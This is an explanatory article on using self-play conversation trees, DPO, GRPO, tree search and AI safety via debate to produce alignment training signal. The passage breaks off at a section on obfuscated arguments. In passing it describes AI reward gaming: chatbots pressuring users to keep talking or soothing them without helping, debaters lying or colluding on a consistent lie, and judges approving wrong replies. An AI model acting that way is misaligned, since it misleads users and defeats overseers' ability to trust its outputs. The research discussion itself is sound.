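# Self-play conversation trees as a source of alignment training signal

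## What a conversation tree is and how it becomes training data

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it to give helpful, honest and safe replies. This later stage, alignment training, needs a signal of which replies are better. Usually, human annotators have provided it by reading two replies to the same prompt and marking the one they prefer. Self-play conversation trees get the signal from models instead. Copies of a model talk to one another, and the conversation splits at chosen turns into several continuations. A judge or a rule scores how each continuation ends, and the scores become training data.

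A conversation tree is a set of conversations that share their opening turns and then diverge. The shared turns are the prefix. Each continuation from a prefix is a branch, and branches from the same prefix are siblings. A branch ends in a leaf, where scoring happens. The model being trained is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries actions and shifts toward the ones that earn reward.

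People have also written such trees by hand. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, released a collection that more than 13,500 volunteers had written and rated. Each tree starts from an opening prompt, every message can have several replies, and any path down from the prompt forms a conversation. Volunteers ranked the assistant replies to the same message, and the project merged conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule. The full release held 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees, but only 10,968 trees were complete, and 52,159 contained only an opening prompt. Kilcher and colleagues remarked that a machine could in principle write either side of the conversation. Unlike the labels in the rest of this subject, the volunteers' rankings reflect a reply's own merits rather than how the conversation went afterwards.

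### Why anyone branches

Cost is one reason to have models do the work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a single preference label costs roughly one dollar to more than ten from a human and less than a cent from a model. Lambert also describes human labels as noisy but fairly unbiased, and synthetic labels as low-noise but biased. This trade is worse than it sounds because averaging over many labels reduces noise but not bias.

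The case for branching is that a label on a single reply covers only how that reply reads, not what it leads to. In a medical interview, for example, an open question may look less sharp than a narrow one but still draw out the symptom that later settles the diagnosis. *Conversation Forests* (Savage, 2025) tested branching with a doctor model that questioned a simulated patient. Another model named a diagnosis from the transcript, and a grader compared it with the known answer, giving full, half or no credit. One version of the training used a tree with four branches per turn, and the other used separate, unbranched conversations. Both generated 20 doctor turns per case.

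Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, earned 49.2% of the available points after training on trees, against 45.4% after training on unbranched conversations and 45.1% with no such training. For Ministral-8B, the corresponding figures were 48.8%, 36.2% and 45.5%. The gap between Ministral's two training methods overstates the benefit of trees, because unbranched training left that model worse than it started. The gain over the untrained models, three to four points in both cases, is a safer measure. Three medical providers also rated the Llama models' questions and found those of the tree-trained model somewhat more open-ended, which is consistent with it having learned something about what a question leads to. These results come from conversations of only two questions each. With four branches per turn, a ten-turn tree would have over a million leaves, and Savage identifies this exponential growth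 as the method's main limitation.

Branching also makes comparisons cleaner. If two separate conversations end with different scores, any turn in either could be the cause. Two sibling branches share the same history until they split, so the difference starts with one turn. But later turns also vary by chance, and one lucky continuation can make a poor reply look good, which is why it helps to grow several leaves under each reply.

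### From leaves to a label

The methods differ in detail but share four steps: generate branches, score the leaves, pass the scores back to earlier turns, and update the policy. *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) trains a counselling model this way. At each of its turns, the model generates several replies. It then continues the conversation from each reply for a few turns with a second model that plays the patient (look-ahead), and an evaluator model scores each result using a questionnaire. The replies with the highest and lowest scores form a training pair, and the conversation continues from the better one. After enough conversations, the policy trains on the pairs and the cycle repeats. Passing scores back is trivial here because each reply has only one simulated continuation and takes its score.

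When a reply has more than one leaf beneath it, someone has to choose a rule for combining the leaf scores into a score for the reply. For example, a prefix might have two candidate replies, A and B. The policy and its partner play out two continuations of each, and a judge scores the four leaves between 0 and 1. A's continuations score 0.9 and 0.3, and B's both score 0.5.

| Rule for passing scores back | Reply A (0.9, 0.3) | Reply B (0.5, 0.5) | Preferred reply |
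|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the continuations | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Worst continuation | 0.3 | 0.5 | B |

Both rows use the same conversations and the same judge, but the label is reversed. A training set built with the first rule would push the policy toward A, and one built with the second toward B.

Averaging makes sense if the simulated partner behaves roughly as real partners will, because the mean then estimates how well the reply does in ordinary use. Assuming the worst makes sense if the other side is an opponent who will look for the damaging answer, or if a single bad outcome matters more than several good ones. But the worst of ten samples is on average lower than the worst of two, so this rule makes a reply's value depend on how many continuations are simulated. It also matters whose turn caused the difference. If A fell to 0.3 because the policy itself blundered two turns later,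 the fault may lie with the later turn, and marking A down would then wrongly train the policy to avoid A.

Even "take the average" hides a choice. Savage averages over all the leaves below a reply. Lyu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, whose trees are of reasoning about images and not of conversation, work upward one level at a time:

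value of a leaf = its score

value of any other node = mean of the values of its children

Averaging over leaves and averaging over children give the same result when all nodes at the same depth have the same number of children. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose a reply has two continuations. One ends immediately with a score of 1, and the other splits into three leaves that each score 0. The average over leaves is 0.25, and the average over children is 0.5.

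### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The simplest thing to make from the tree is a preference pair: two replies to the same prefix, one marked as better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The standard statistical model of such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each reply a hidden reward r and lets the chance that reply w beats reply l depend only on the difference:

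P(w beats l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The older way to use the pairs is to fit a separate reward model to them, then train the policy to earn high reward while staying close to a fixed starting copy of itself, the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. One can solve that training problem on paper, which gives the best policy in terms of the reward, and then turn the equation round to get the reward in terms of the policy. A reply's reward comes out as β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put this into the Bradley-Terry model and the extra term cancels, because both replies answer the same prompt. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

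loss = −log σ( β · log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − β · log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) )

Here x is the prefix, w the winning reply and l the losing one. π(w|x) is the probability the policy gives to w after x, π₀(w|x) is the same for the reference policy, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The loss falls as the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the same ratio under the reference policy. The cancellation is also a mathematical reason for using siblings, because the leftover terms would not cancel if the two replies followed different prefixes.

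In the example, suppose β is 0.1 and the winner is chosen by averaging, which makes it A. Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to about 0.626. If the winner were chosen by the worst-case rule instead, it would be B, and the same change would raise the loss to about 0.765.

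The loss does not include the scores themselves, so it treats a pair scored 0.6 and 0.5 the same as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1. Baruch and colleagues therefore discard pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.1. This removes the most doubtful labels, but the loss still treats all the remaining pairs the same.

### Rewards and the group-relative advantage

The other common route keeps the scores and uses them as rewards. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of an output when it did better than some baseline and lower it when it did worse; the difference from the baseline is the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a version called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, that takes the baseline from the other outputs. The policy answers the same question many times, 64 in that work, and each answer gets

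advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the update multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. The update also limits how much a change in that ratio can increase the objective in one step. A penalty for drifting from the reference policy serves the same purpose as β in DPO.

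In a tree, siblings form a natural group. With averaged values of 0.6 and 0.5, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.05, so A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1. The worst-case rule gives −1 and +1. Two siblings always get plus and minus one unless they tie, so here too the advantages don't reflect the size of the gap. They can reflect it only with three or more siblings. One level down, the two continuations of A get +1 and −1, while those of B, tied at 0.5, both get 0. The later turns under B therefore provide no training signal, although they took as much compute to generate. Savage skipped training cases in which the rewards varied too little. Lyu and colleagues measured the share of advantages that are not zero and found that it declined during ordinary GRPO training as the sampled answers grew more alike.

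Comparing siblings also changes which turns get credit. Ordinary GRPO would treat the example as four separate conversations and give every turn in a conversation the same advantage, so reply A would be reinforced in one and discouraged in the other. The tree can credit A for its average and attribute the difference between 0.9 and 0.3 to the turns that followed. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for training models that act in software environments, instead compares each sibling with the others at the branch point and passes the resulting advantage back to the shared earlier steps, multiplied by a discount λ between 0 and 1. This discount is an adjustable counterpart to the choice that flipped the label in the example. At λ = 1 the earlier steps receive the full signal, and as λ approaches 0 only the step at the branch point does.

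### Self-play without a conversation

"Self-play" has a second meaning in this literature. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, in which the model writes replies to existing prompts instead of holding a conversation. Each prompt already has a human-written reply, and the previous version of the model writes another. The new version trains on these pairs, with the human reply as the winner and the model's as the loser, using a loss of the same form as DPO's. It then writes the replies for the next round. Over several rounds, the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16.

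SPIN needs no judge because the label depends only on who wrote the reply. This also limits how much the model can improve, since Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches its optimum only when the model's replies have the same distribution as the human ones. Liao, Song and Lu later objected in *DRIFT* that SPIN penalises a whole reply even when most of it was right. They mask the words that the human and model replies share and train on the rest. A tree does something similar for turns, since sibling replies share the whole conversation before them.

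In conversational self-play, copies or earlier versions of the model fill the roles in an exchange. No human reply identifies the winner, so the label has to come from a judgment of how the conversation went. The trees of Savage and Baruch and colleagues are similar, except that a fixed model plays the partner.

### Where the verdict comes from

When a program or a reference answer can determine whether a response is correct, the training is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term for training in which a checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else. This suits mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues note that such rewards capture only a narrow notion of quality and leave out safety and tone, among other qualities, which are much of what alignment training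 is for.

Where no checker exists, a model can supply the preference or the score. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found it comparable to training on human feedback for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. RLAIF also improved on a model trained only on example replies, even when the labeller was the same checkpoint the policy started from, so a model can improve using its own judgments, at least on those tasks. But the reward measures what the labeller approves of, so training also rewards replies that the labeller wrongly approves of. A score from another model is therefore a different kind of evidence from a score against known answers, even when both are given as percentages.

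The verdicts in a conversation tree come from three main sources. A human or model judge can read an exchange and decide who made the better case, as in debate, where one copy of the model defends an answer and another attacks it. Written principles can replace part of the judge's work. In constitutional training, a model criticises and compares replies using a list of rules that people wrote. Finally, the answer that most copies reach can be treated as the right one.

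## Growing and scoring a tree of simulated conversations

A full conversation tree grows exponentially, so any practical method has to skip most of it. The methods differ mainly in which branches they skip and how far they simulate the rest. Preference Tree Optimization, the counselling system of Baruch and colleagues, uses about the simplest rule possible, keeping only the best branch at each turn.

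### Following the best reply

The system trains a therapist model for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about changing a habit. In each round, the model writes N candidate replies at every turn, the program extends each reply by K messages, and the best and worst replies become a preference pair for DPO.

The look-ahead messages serve only to score the reply. The patient model then writes a new answer to the winning reply, so the main conversation may not follow the look-ahead that made it win. K counts messages from both sides, so a look-ahead of 5 covers about two and a half exchanges. When K is 0, the evaluator scores a conversation that ends with the reply.

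*CollabLLM* (2025) gives a more general definition of the quantity that look-ahead estimates. The value of a reply is the score of the whole conversation, averaged over the ways it might continue after that reply. Baruch and colleagues estimate that average from a single continuation, which they cut off after five messages.

Baruch and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a small open model not yet trained to follow instructions, as their starting policy. GPT-3.5 played the patient and the evaluator under separate prompts, and it also graded the finished models. The 96 patient profiles varied in gender, age, problem (smoking or obesity), its duration, earlier attempts to fix it, and willingness to cooperate. The researchers ran seven rounds with no look-ahead and seven with a look-ahead of 5, and tested the model on 96 conversations after every round.

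The evaluator answered five questions about satisfaction with the session and seventeen about the working alliance, which is roughly the bond between therapist and patient. The final score is the average of the two questionnaire scores, so each satisfaction question counts 3.4 times as much as each alliance question. Some alliance questions are odd targets for motivational interviewing. One is about whether the therapist took charge of the conversation, although the client is meant to lead in this kind of counselling.

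| Round | Satisfaction, K = 0 | Alliance, K = 0 | Final, K = 0 | Satisfaction, K = 5 | Alliance, K = 5 | Final, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.521 | 3.385 | 3.453 | 3.521 | 3.385 | 3.453 |
| 1 | 3.863 | 3.452 | 3.657 | 3.898 | 3.523 | 3.710 |
| 2 | 3.750 | 3.435 | 3.593 | 3.969 | 3.618 | 3.794 |
| 3 | 3.796 | 3.567 | 3.682 | 4.050 | 3.683 | 3.866 |
| 4 | 3.969 | 3.585 | 3.777 | 3.981 | 3.605 | 3.793 |
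| 5 | 3.744 | 3.478 | 3.611 | 4.225 | 3.660 | 3.942 |
| 6 | 3.794 | 3.494 | 3.644 | 4.112 | 3.656 | 3.884 |
| 7 | 3.677 | 3.452 | 3.565 | 4.190 | 3.775 | 3.982 |

Every trained model scored above the untrained one. The best model without look-ahead (round 4) gained 0.32 points, and the best with look-ahead (round 7) gained 0.53. Both gains were statistically significant. The difference between these two models was not significant on the final score (p = 0.08) but was significant on the working alliance (p = 0.03).

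That test is somewhat biased against look-ahead because it compares the best round of each run, and the run without look-ahead peaked early and then declined. The look-ahead model was ahead in all seven rounds, and by round 7 the gap was 0.42. But each round builds on the one before, so the seven results aren't independent. There was also only one training run per setting, and a second pair of runs could look different. The look-ahead run also simulated six messages for every candidate instead of one. Perhaps the other run would have caught up if it had used the same compute on more candidates or more patients.

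The standard deviation of the final score also fell, from 0.740 in the untrained model to 0.414 after seven rounds with look-ahead, so there were fewer very bad sessions. The average conversation shortened from 43.7 turns to 34.4.

### What a bigger tree costs

Suppose the policy writes 4 candidate replies at each of 10 decision points and simulates 5 messages ahead from each reply. Continuing only from the best reply at each point takes 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 simulated messages, plus the 40 candidate replies. Continuing from every reply produces a tree with 4^10, or 1,048,576, leaves. If the conversation doubles in length, the number of simulated messages doubles to 400, while the number of leaves in the full tree grows to about a trillion.

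Full expansion would produce an unbalanced training set even with unlimited compute. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* that each level of the tree has several times as many replies as the level above, so training concentrates on the end of the conversation. In the example, three quarters of the tree's replies belong to the last turn.

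Following the winner has the opposite kind of blind spot. The main conversation only ever contains the replies that scored best, so the policy gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Peng and colleagues continue from a randomly chosen reply instead. They also branch within the look-ahead, and make the look-ahead shorter as the conversation goes on:

look-ahead at turn i = round( c · ln(L − i + 1) )

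Here L is the maximum number of turns and c is a setting. With L = 10 and c = 1, the look-ahead is two exchanges for the first six turns, one for the next three and none for the last. If each turn has four candidates and each simulated step tries two replies, the total is 168 exchanges, or about 340 messages. The number of exchanges now grows as a power of the conversation's length rather than exponentially.

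Peng and colleagues reward the chatbot according to a simulated user's estimated willingness to keep talking, but a chatbot can keep people talking without doing them any good. They note that it could game such a reward by asking repetitive questions or pressuring users to stay. They make the simulated user stricter as training proceeds, which makes the reward harder to earn, but it is still based on willingness to keep talking.

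A program can also save work by processing a shared prefix once and reusing the result. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), TreePO reduced the computation needed to generate text by up to 43% in this way. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) applies the same idea to the training step. Each tree then takes less computation, but a full tree still grows exponentially.

### Monte Carlo tree search

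The methods so far simulate a plainly bad candidate as much as a promising one. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, simulates the promising ones more. It starts at the current turn and moves down the tree, picking a reply at each level. When it reaches the end of a branch, it adds new replies and estimates how well the conversation will go from there. It then updates the average score of every reply on the path and starts again from the current turn.

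The important part is how it picks a reply on the way down. A common rule chooses the reply a, in conversation s, with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + λ · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the reply's average score, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited this point in the conversation, and N(s, a) is the number of times it chose this reply there. The second term is a bonus for replies that the search has rarely tried. For example, suppose reply A averages 0.6 over 15 visits and reply B averages 0.5 over 5. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.05 for A and 1.27 for B, so the search tries B next. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.64 and 0.58, so it tries A.

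In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) used this kind of search to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. Their system, GDP-Zero, needs no training. It prompts ChatGPT to propose the next move, play both speakers and estimate the chance of success. To get that estimate, GDP-Zero asks the simulated person whether they would like to donate, samples ten answers and scores each from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation.

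Conversation is harder to search than Go because the same message can get many different answers. If the search stores one unlikely answer, everything below it in the tree depends on that answer. GDP-Zero therefore builds its tree from types of move, such as a logical appeal, rather than exact wording. It writes several versions of the dialogue for the same sequence of moves, so the score doesn't depend on any single version. Among the components Yu and colleagues tested by removing them, this one contributed most to persuasiveness.

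The gains were modest and the search was slow. With 5 simulations per turn, each turn took 18 seconds, and a ChatGPT judge preferred GDP-Zero's replies to plain ChatGPT's in 50.65% of comparisons, no better than chance. With 50 simulations, the judge preferred GDP-Zero's replies in 59.32% of comparisons, but each turn took 740 seconds. Yu and colleagues also had 35 to 40 people talk to each system, with GDP-Zero running 10 simulations per turn. On five-point scales, people rated GDP-Zero more convincing than plain ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The average probability of donating was 0.79 with GDP-Zero and 0.73 with ChatGPT, a small difference given a standard deviation of almost 0.4.

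In *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) sped up the search by taking the language model out of the simulation. Their system, SCOPE, represents a conversation as a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings. One small model, trained on existing chats, predicts where the next exchange will move the point, and another predicts the reward there. The language model only writes the candidate replies. SCOPE earned more reward with one second of planning than ordinary tree search did with 70 seconds.

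Searching more than about four exchanges ahead brought SCOPE no further benefit. This is the best available hint about how far to look ahead, and it is somewhat further than the two and a half exchanges in the counselling study. It is only a hint because SCOPE's rewards were narrow and a language model played the user. One reward was the length of the user's replies, which could grow because the user is interested or has to keep explaining. The other was a classifier's harmfulness score.

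GDP-Zero and SCOPE both choose replies during a live conversation without changing the model's weights. Speed matters less when the search only produces training data, but at 740 seconds per turn, a thousand ten-turn conversations would still take about 86 days if run one after another.

### Choosing where to branch during training

The 2026 survey describes search inside the reinforcement learning loop as a still largely open problem. Most of that year's work on it concerns agents that browse, search or write code, where results can often be checked. Much of the disagreement is about where to branch, and *TreeHCA* (2026) compares several approaches. Tree-GRPO, from *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), branches from randomly chosen earlier steps. AT²PO gives priority to steps where the model's output was uncertain and penalizes returning to the same step too often. AEPO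 first makes a pilot attempt and uses it to divide the budget between fresh starts and branches.

Other methods branch according to how useful a partial attempt looks. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), which is about search agents, is more likely to expand steps it rates as more informative. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores unfinished attempts, branches from the good ones and stops those that have gone wrong. This improved results by up to 5.0 points on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and up to 9.3 on FrozenLake, a simple grid game. *TSR* (2026) similarly keeps several partial attempts going and prunes the weaker ones before each update.

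These rules may not carry over to conversation. A model's next words may be uncertain because the choice is important, or only because several greetings would work equally well. Scoring unfinished attempts is also riskier without a checker, since a judge's mistake would affect which branches are grown as well as which ones score best.

### Which turns get the credit

Suppose a conversation ends badly. Training could discourage everything the model said in it, only one turn, or some stretch in between.

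The simplest and crudest option is to give the whole conversation a single reward. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions this way, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal credit. *EIBench* (2026), which simulates upset users, adds a reward for each turn. The simulator tracks how upset the user is and how willing they are to engage, and the model earns a reward for each reply that improves the user's state. This method needs no tree, but it rewards local improvement whether or not the conversation ends well, so the model can earn reward for soothing the user without helping them.

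A tree makes it possible to combine a turn's own quality with what it leads to. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, also work on motivational interviewing. Their conversations run in a single line up to a chosen turn, and then branch at both the coach's and the client's messages. A judge model scores every coach message from 1 to 5 on three qualities, one of which is empathy, and the program passes the scores up the tree:

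value of a message = its own score + γ · (average value of the messages that follow it)

Client messages have no score of their own, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose the coach can ask an open question that scores 3 or give advice that scores 4. The coach's next messages score 5 and 4 in the two branches below the question, and 2 and 3 in the two below the advice. Without a discount (γ = 1), adding the average of these later scores makes the question worth 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 and the advice worth 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, so the question ranks higher despite its lower initial score.

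A coach message beats another only if it is at least as good on all three qualities and better on at least one. This stops the policy from learning to show more empathy while coaching worse, but the program has to discard every pair in which each message is better at something. Long and colleagues also train the client model on the reversed preferences, so it learns to say things that the coach handles badly. They report that training both sides works substantially better than training one. I think the risk is that the simulated client becomes difficult in ways that real clients are not.

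*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit to segments, meaning a few consecutive turns. It uses SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations, such as negotiations, in which each participant has a private goal. When the model scores below 7 out of 10 on its goal, GPT-4o identifies the turn that went wrong. The model then replays the conversation five times from just before that turn, which in effect creates a tree with a single branching point. If the best replay is better than the original, GPT-4o selects the segment that made the difference, and the program pairs it with a segment of equal length from the failed conversation.

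The equal length has a mathematical purpose. In ordinary DPO, an unknown term cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. After the first turn of a segment, the two conversations have different histories, so that argument no longer works. Ma and colleagues reformulate the problem so that the unknown term is the same constant for every turn, whatever its history. Each turn then contributes one copy, and the copies cancel if both segments have the same number of turns. The resulting loss looks like DPO's, with a sum over the turns t of the segment:

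loss = −log σ( Σₜ β · [ log( π(wₜ|hₜ) / π₀(wₜ|hₜ) ) − log( π(lₜ|h′ₜ) / π₀(lₜ|h′ₜ) ) ] )

Here wₜ and lₜ are the messages in the better and worse segments, and hₜ and h′ₜ are the histories before them.

The table gives the scores when Llama-3.1-8B talked to a copy of itself. ETO and DMPO are two earlier methods that compare whole conversations.

| Training | Goal (0 to 10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) |
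|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4-turbo only | 7.81 | 3.05 |
| Then single turns (DPO) | 7.95 | 3.28 |
| Then whole conversations (ETO) | 8.29 | 3.39 |
| Then whole conversations (DMPO) | 8.28 | 3.37 |
| Then segments (SDPO) | 8.56 | 3.69 |

Segments fixed at three turns scored 8.40 on the goal and those fixed at five scored 8.34, so longer was not better. When the failed segment had three turns and the better one had only one, the trained model could no longer hold a conversation. This fits the theory, although training on mismatched amounts of text might cause problems for other reasons.

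GPT-4o was involved in almost every step, including the final scoring, so the ranking of methods depends heavily on its preferences. Ma and colleagues checked its choice of faulty turn in 40 pairs. On average, the three checkers agreed with about 27 choices, found about 11 ambiguous and rejected 2. That is decent agreement, but the ambiguous cases suggest that the turn where a conversation went wrong is often not well defined.

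### Branching over roles

The branches of a tree can also come from different roles. In *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a generator drafts an answer to a question, a verifier criticises the draft and a refiner writes the final answer. All three begin as copies of the same model. Each role produces three outputs for each input it receives, which gives 3 drafts, 9 critiques and 27 final answers per question. The program scores each final answer 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the scores back up the tree. Any draft or critique with an average above 0.5 counts as correct.

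This scoring can label a wrong draft as correct. If 6 of the 9 final answers below a wrong draft are right, its value is 0.67, so it counts as correct and becomes an example for the generator to imitate. That makes sense if the three roles always work together, since a draft that is easy to repair is nearly as good as a right one, but much less sense if the generator will be used alone.

All three roles train by imitating their correct outputs, and the verifier and refiner then train on preference pairs with DPO. Motwani and colleagues report a jump from 49.50% to 57.25% on MATH, a set of competition problems. That figure compares a single untrained model with three trained roles whose final answer is a majority vote over three runs. Comparing the three roles before and after training, with and without the vote, gives a more useful picture:

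| Test | Untrained, no vote | Trained, no vote | Untrained, vote | Trained, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.75 | 52.25 | 53.50 | 57.25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.50 | 77.50 | 79.00 | 81.50 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.75 | 83.50 | 87.00 | 90.50 |

Without voting, the training barely improved Llama-3.1-8B's scores. With voting, it added 2.5 to 4 points, but the standard deviation between runs was often that large. Motwani and colleagues say that the trained system solves new problems but sometimes hallucinates, and that voting removes these errors. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a smaller model without instruction training, gained much more, rising from 60.50% to 71.00% on GSM8K without voting. So training on the tree probably does help, but models that developers have already fine-tuned gain less from it. These scores are at least checked against known answers, unlike those for counselling and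 negotiation.

### When the tree made the model worse

The clearest evidence against conversation trees comes from Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to recommend books, games and local businesses by talking to simulated users. For the same 500 tasks, the tree methods used 2,500 simulated conversations, methods that judge whole conversations used 1,000, and their own method, ECPO, used 500. The tree methods left the agent less interactive than before, while ECPO did best. (One of the tree methods is also called SDPO, but it has nothing to do with segments.)

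ECPO simulates each conversation without branching. After each reply, the simulated user gives a satisfaction score out of 5 and explains what was wrong. If the score is below 4, another model rewrites the reply to fix the problem while changing as little as possible. The rewritten reply and the original become a preference pair.

Feng and colleagues think the trees probably failed because of noise, since the simulated user's random choices later in the conversation can decide which reply wins. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. If four replies are equally good and luck in the continuation shifts each score with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 0.41 on average, and the program will record a meaningless preference. A minimum margin of 0.1, like the one in the counselling study, would filter out fewer than 2% of these pairs.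 Simulating more continuations per reply would help, but halving the noise takes four times as many.

Another explanation, which Feng and colleagues partly give, is that a tree can only select from replies the policy already produces. If all of them are poor, the selected reply is poor too, whereas ECPO brings in better text from a second model. So the experiment compares two sources of good replies as much as it compares branching with not branching.

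Outside text does not always help, though. When Ma and colleagues replaced the model's own replays with GPT-4-turbo's, the replays scored higher, but the trained model's goal score was lower, at 8.11 instead of 8.42. They noticed that their model assigned much lower probability to GPT-4-turbo's messages than to its own. ECPO's light edits may avoid this problem by staying close to what the policy would have generated.

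ECPO made the agent nicer to talk to but hardly any better at recommending the right item. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate against an agent built on GPT-4o mini rose from 0.48 to 0.57 on books, from 0.42 to 0.56 on games and from 0.47 to 0.63 on businesses. Human annotators also preferred it to that agent. But the share of conversations in which it recommended the item the user wanted only rose from 0.54 to 0.56 on books and from 0.44 to 0.45 on businesses, and stayed at 0.41 on games.

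## Debate as a tree of moves with a judge at the end

In the conversations described so far, the policy's partner is usually a patient, a client or a customer, and a reply does well if that person reacts well. Debate replaces the partner with an opponent, a second copy of the model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly.

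Both copies see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner of this zero-sum game. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the first debater's expected payoff is the probability p that the judge accepts its case, and the second's is 1 − p. Neither debater has to lie in the 2018 game, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. After training, a user can skip the debate and just ask for the answer.

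### Why a single path might be enough

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A complete case for Bali would include every point in its favour, every objection and every reply. These form a tree far too large to read, so the judge sees only one path through it. But if both debaters always make their strongest move, that path should lead to the same verdict as the whole tree.

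When scores pass back up this tree, a position where Alice moves gets the score of her best available statement, and the worst-case rule applies where Bob moves.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, suggests how powerful debate could be. Suppose the judge H can only check simple statements about a question q. Alice states x and Bob states y.

no debaters: H(q)

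Alice alone: there is an x such that H(q, x)

Alice, then Bob: there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds a "there is" or "for every", but the judge's task stays easy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

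For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^100. Bob thinks she is wrong, so she has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and so on until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The range contains about 10^30 numbers, but the debate takes only a hundred rounds.

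The 2018 experiment was much smaller. A neural network judged handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players who saw the whole image each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels. Irving and colleagues assigned one player to lie and used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the moves. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2%, and the honest player won 85.2% of the time. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The players could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, so the experiment provides little evidence about false statements.

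### What has to hold

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues leave this for experiments to settle and discuss several ways it could fail. The judge might be too weak. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so it may be hard to convince a judge that a familiar falsehood is wrong. Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and a judge who follows one line of argument doesn't see how they add up.

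The debaters also need to be about equally strong, or the stronger one could lie in ways the other can't expose. Self-play mostly ensures this because both debaters share the same weights, although speaking first or last may still be an advantage.

Training is less certain to settle on honesty. If both copies learn to be honest, they have no lies left to expose and may forget how to expose them, and then a copy that drifts back into lying will win for a while. Keeping older versions of the model as opponents can help, but it doesn't guarantee an honest outcome. Nobody has a measure of honesty to base a reward on, so if training rewarded both copies for being honest instead of making them compete, they could tell the same consistent lie and both be rewarded.

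### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting example also assumes that Bob always knows which half of the range is wrong. He can know this in the theory because he has unlimited computing power, which a real model lacks.

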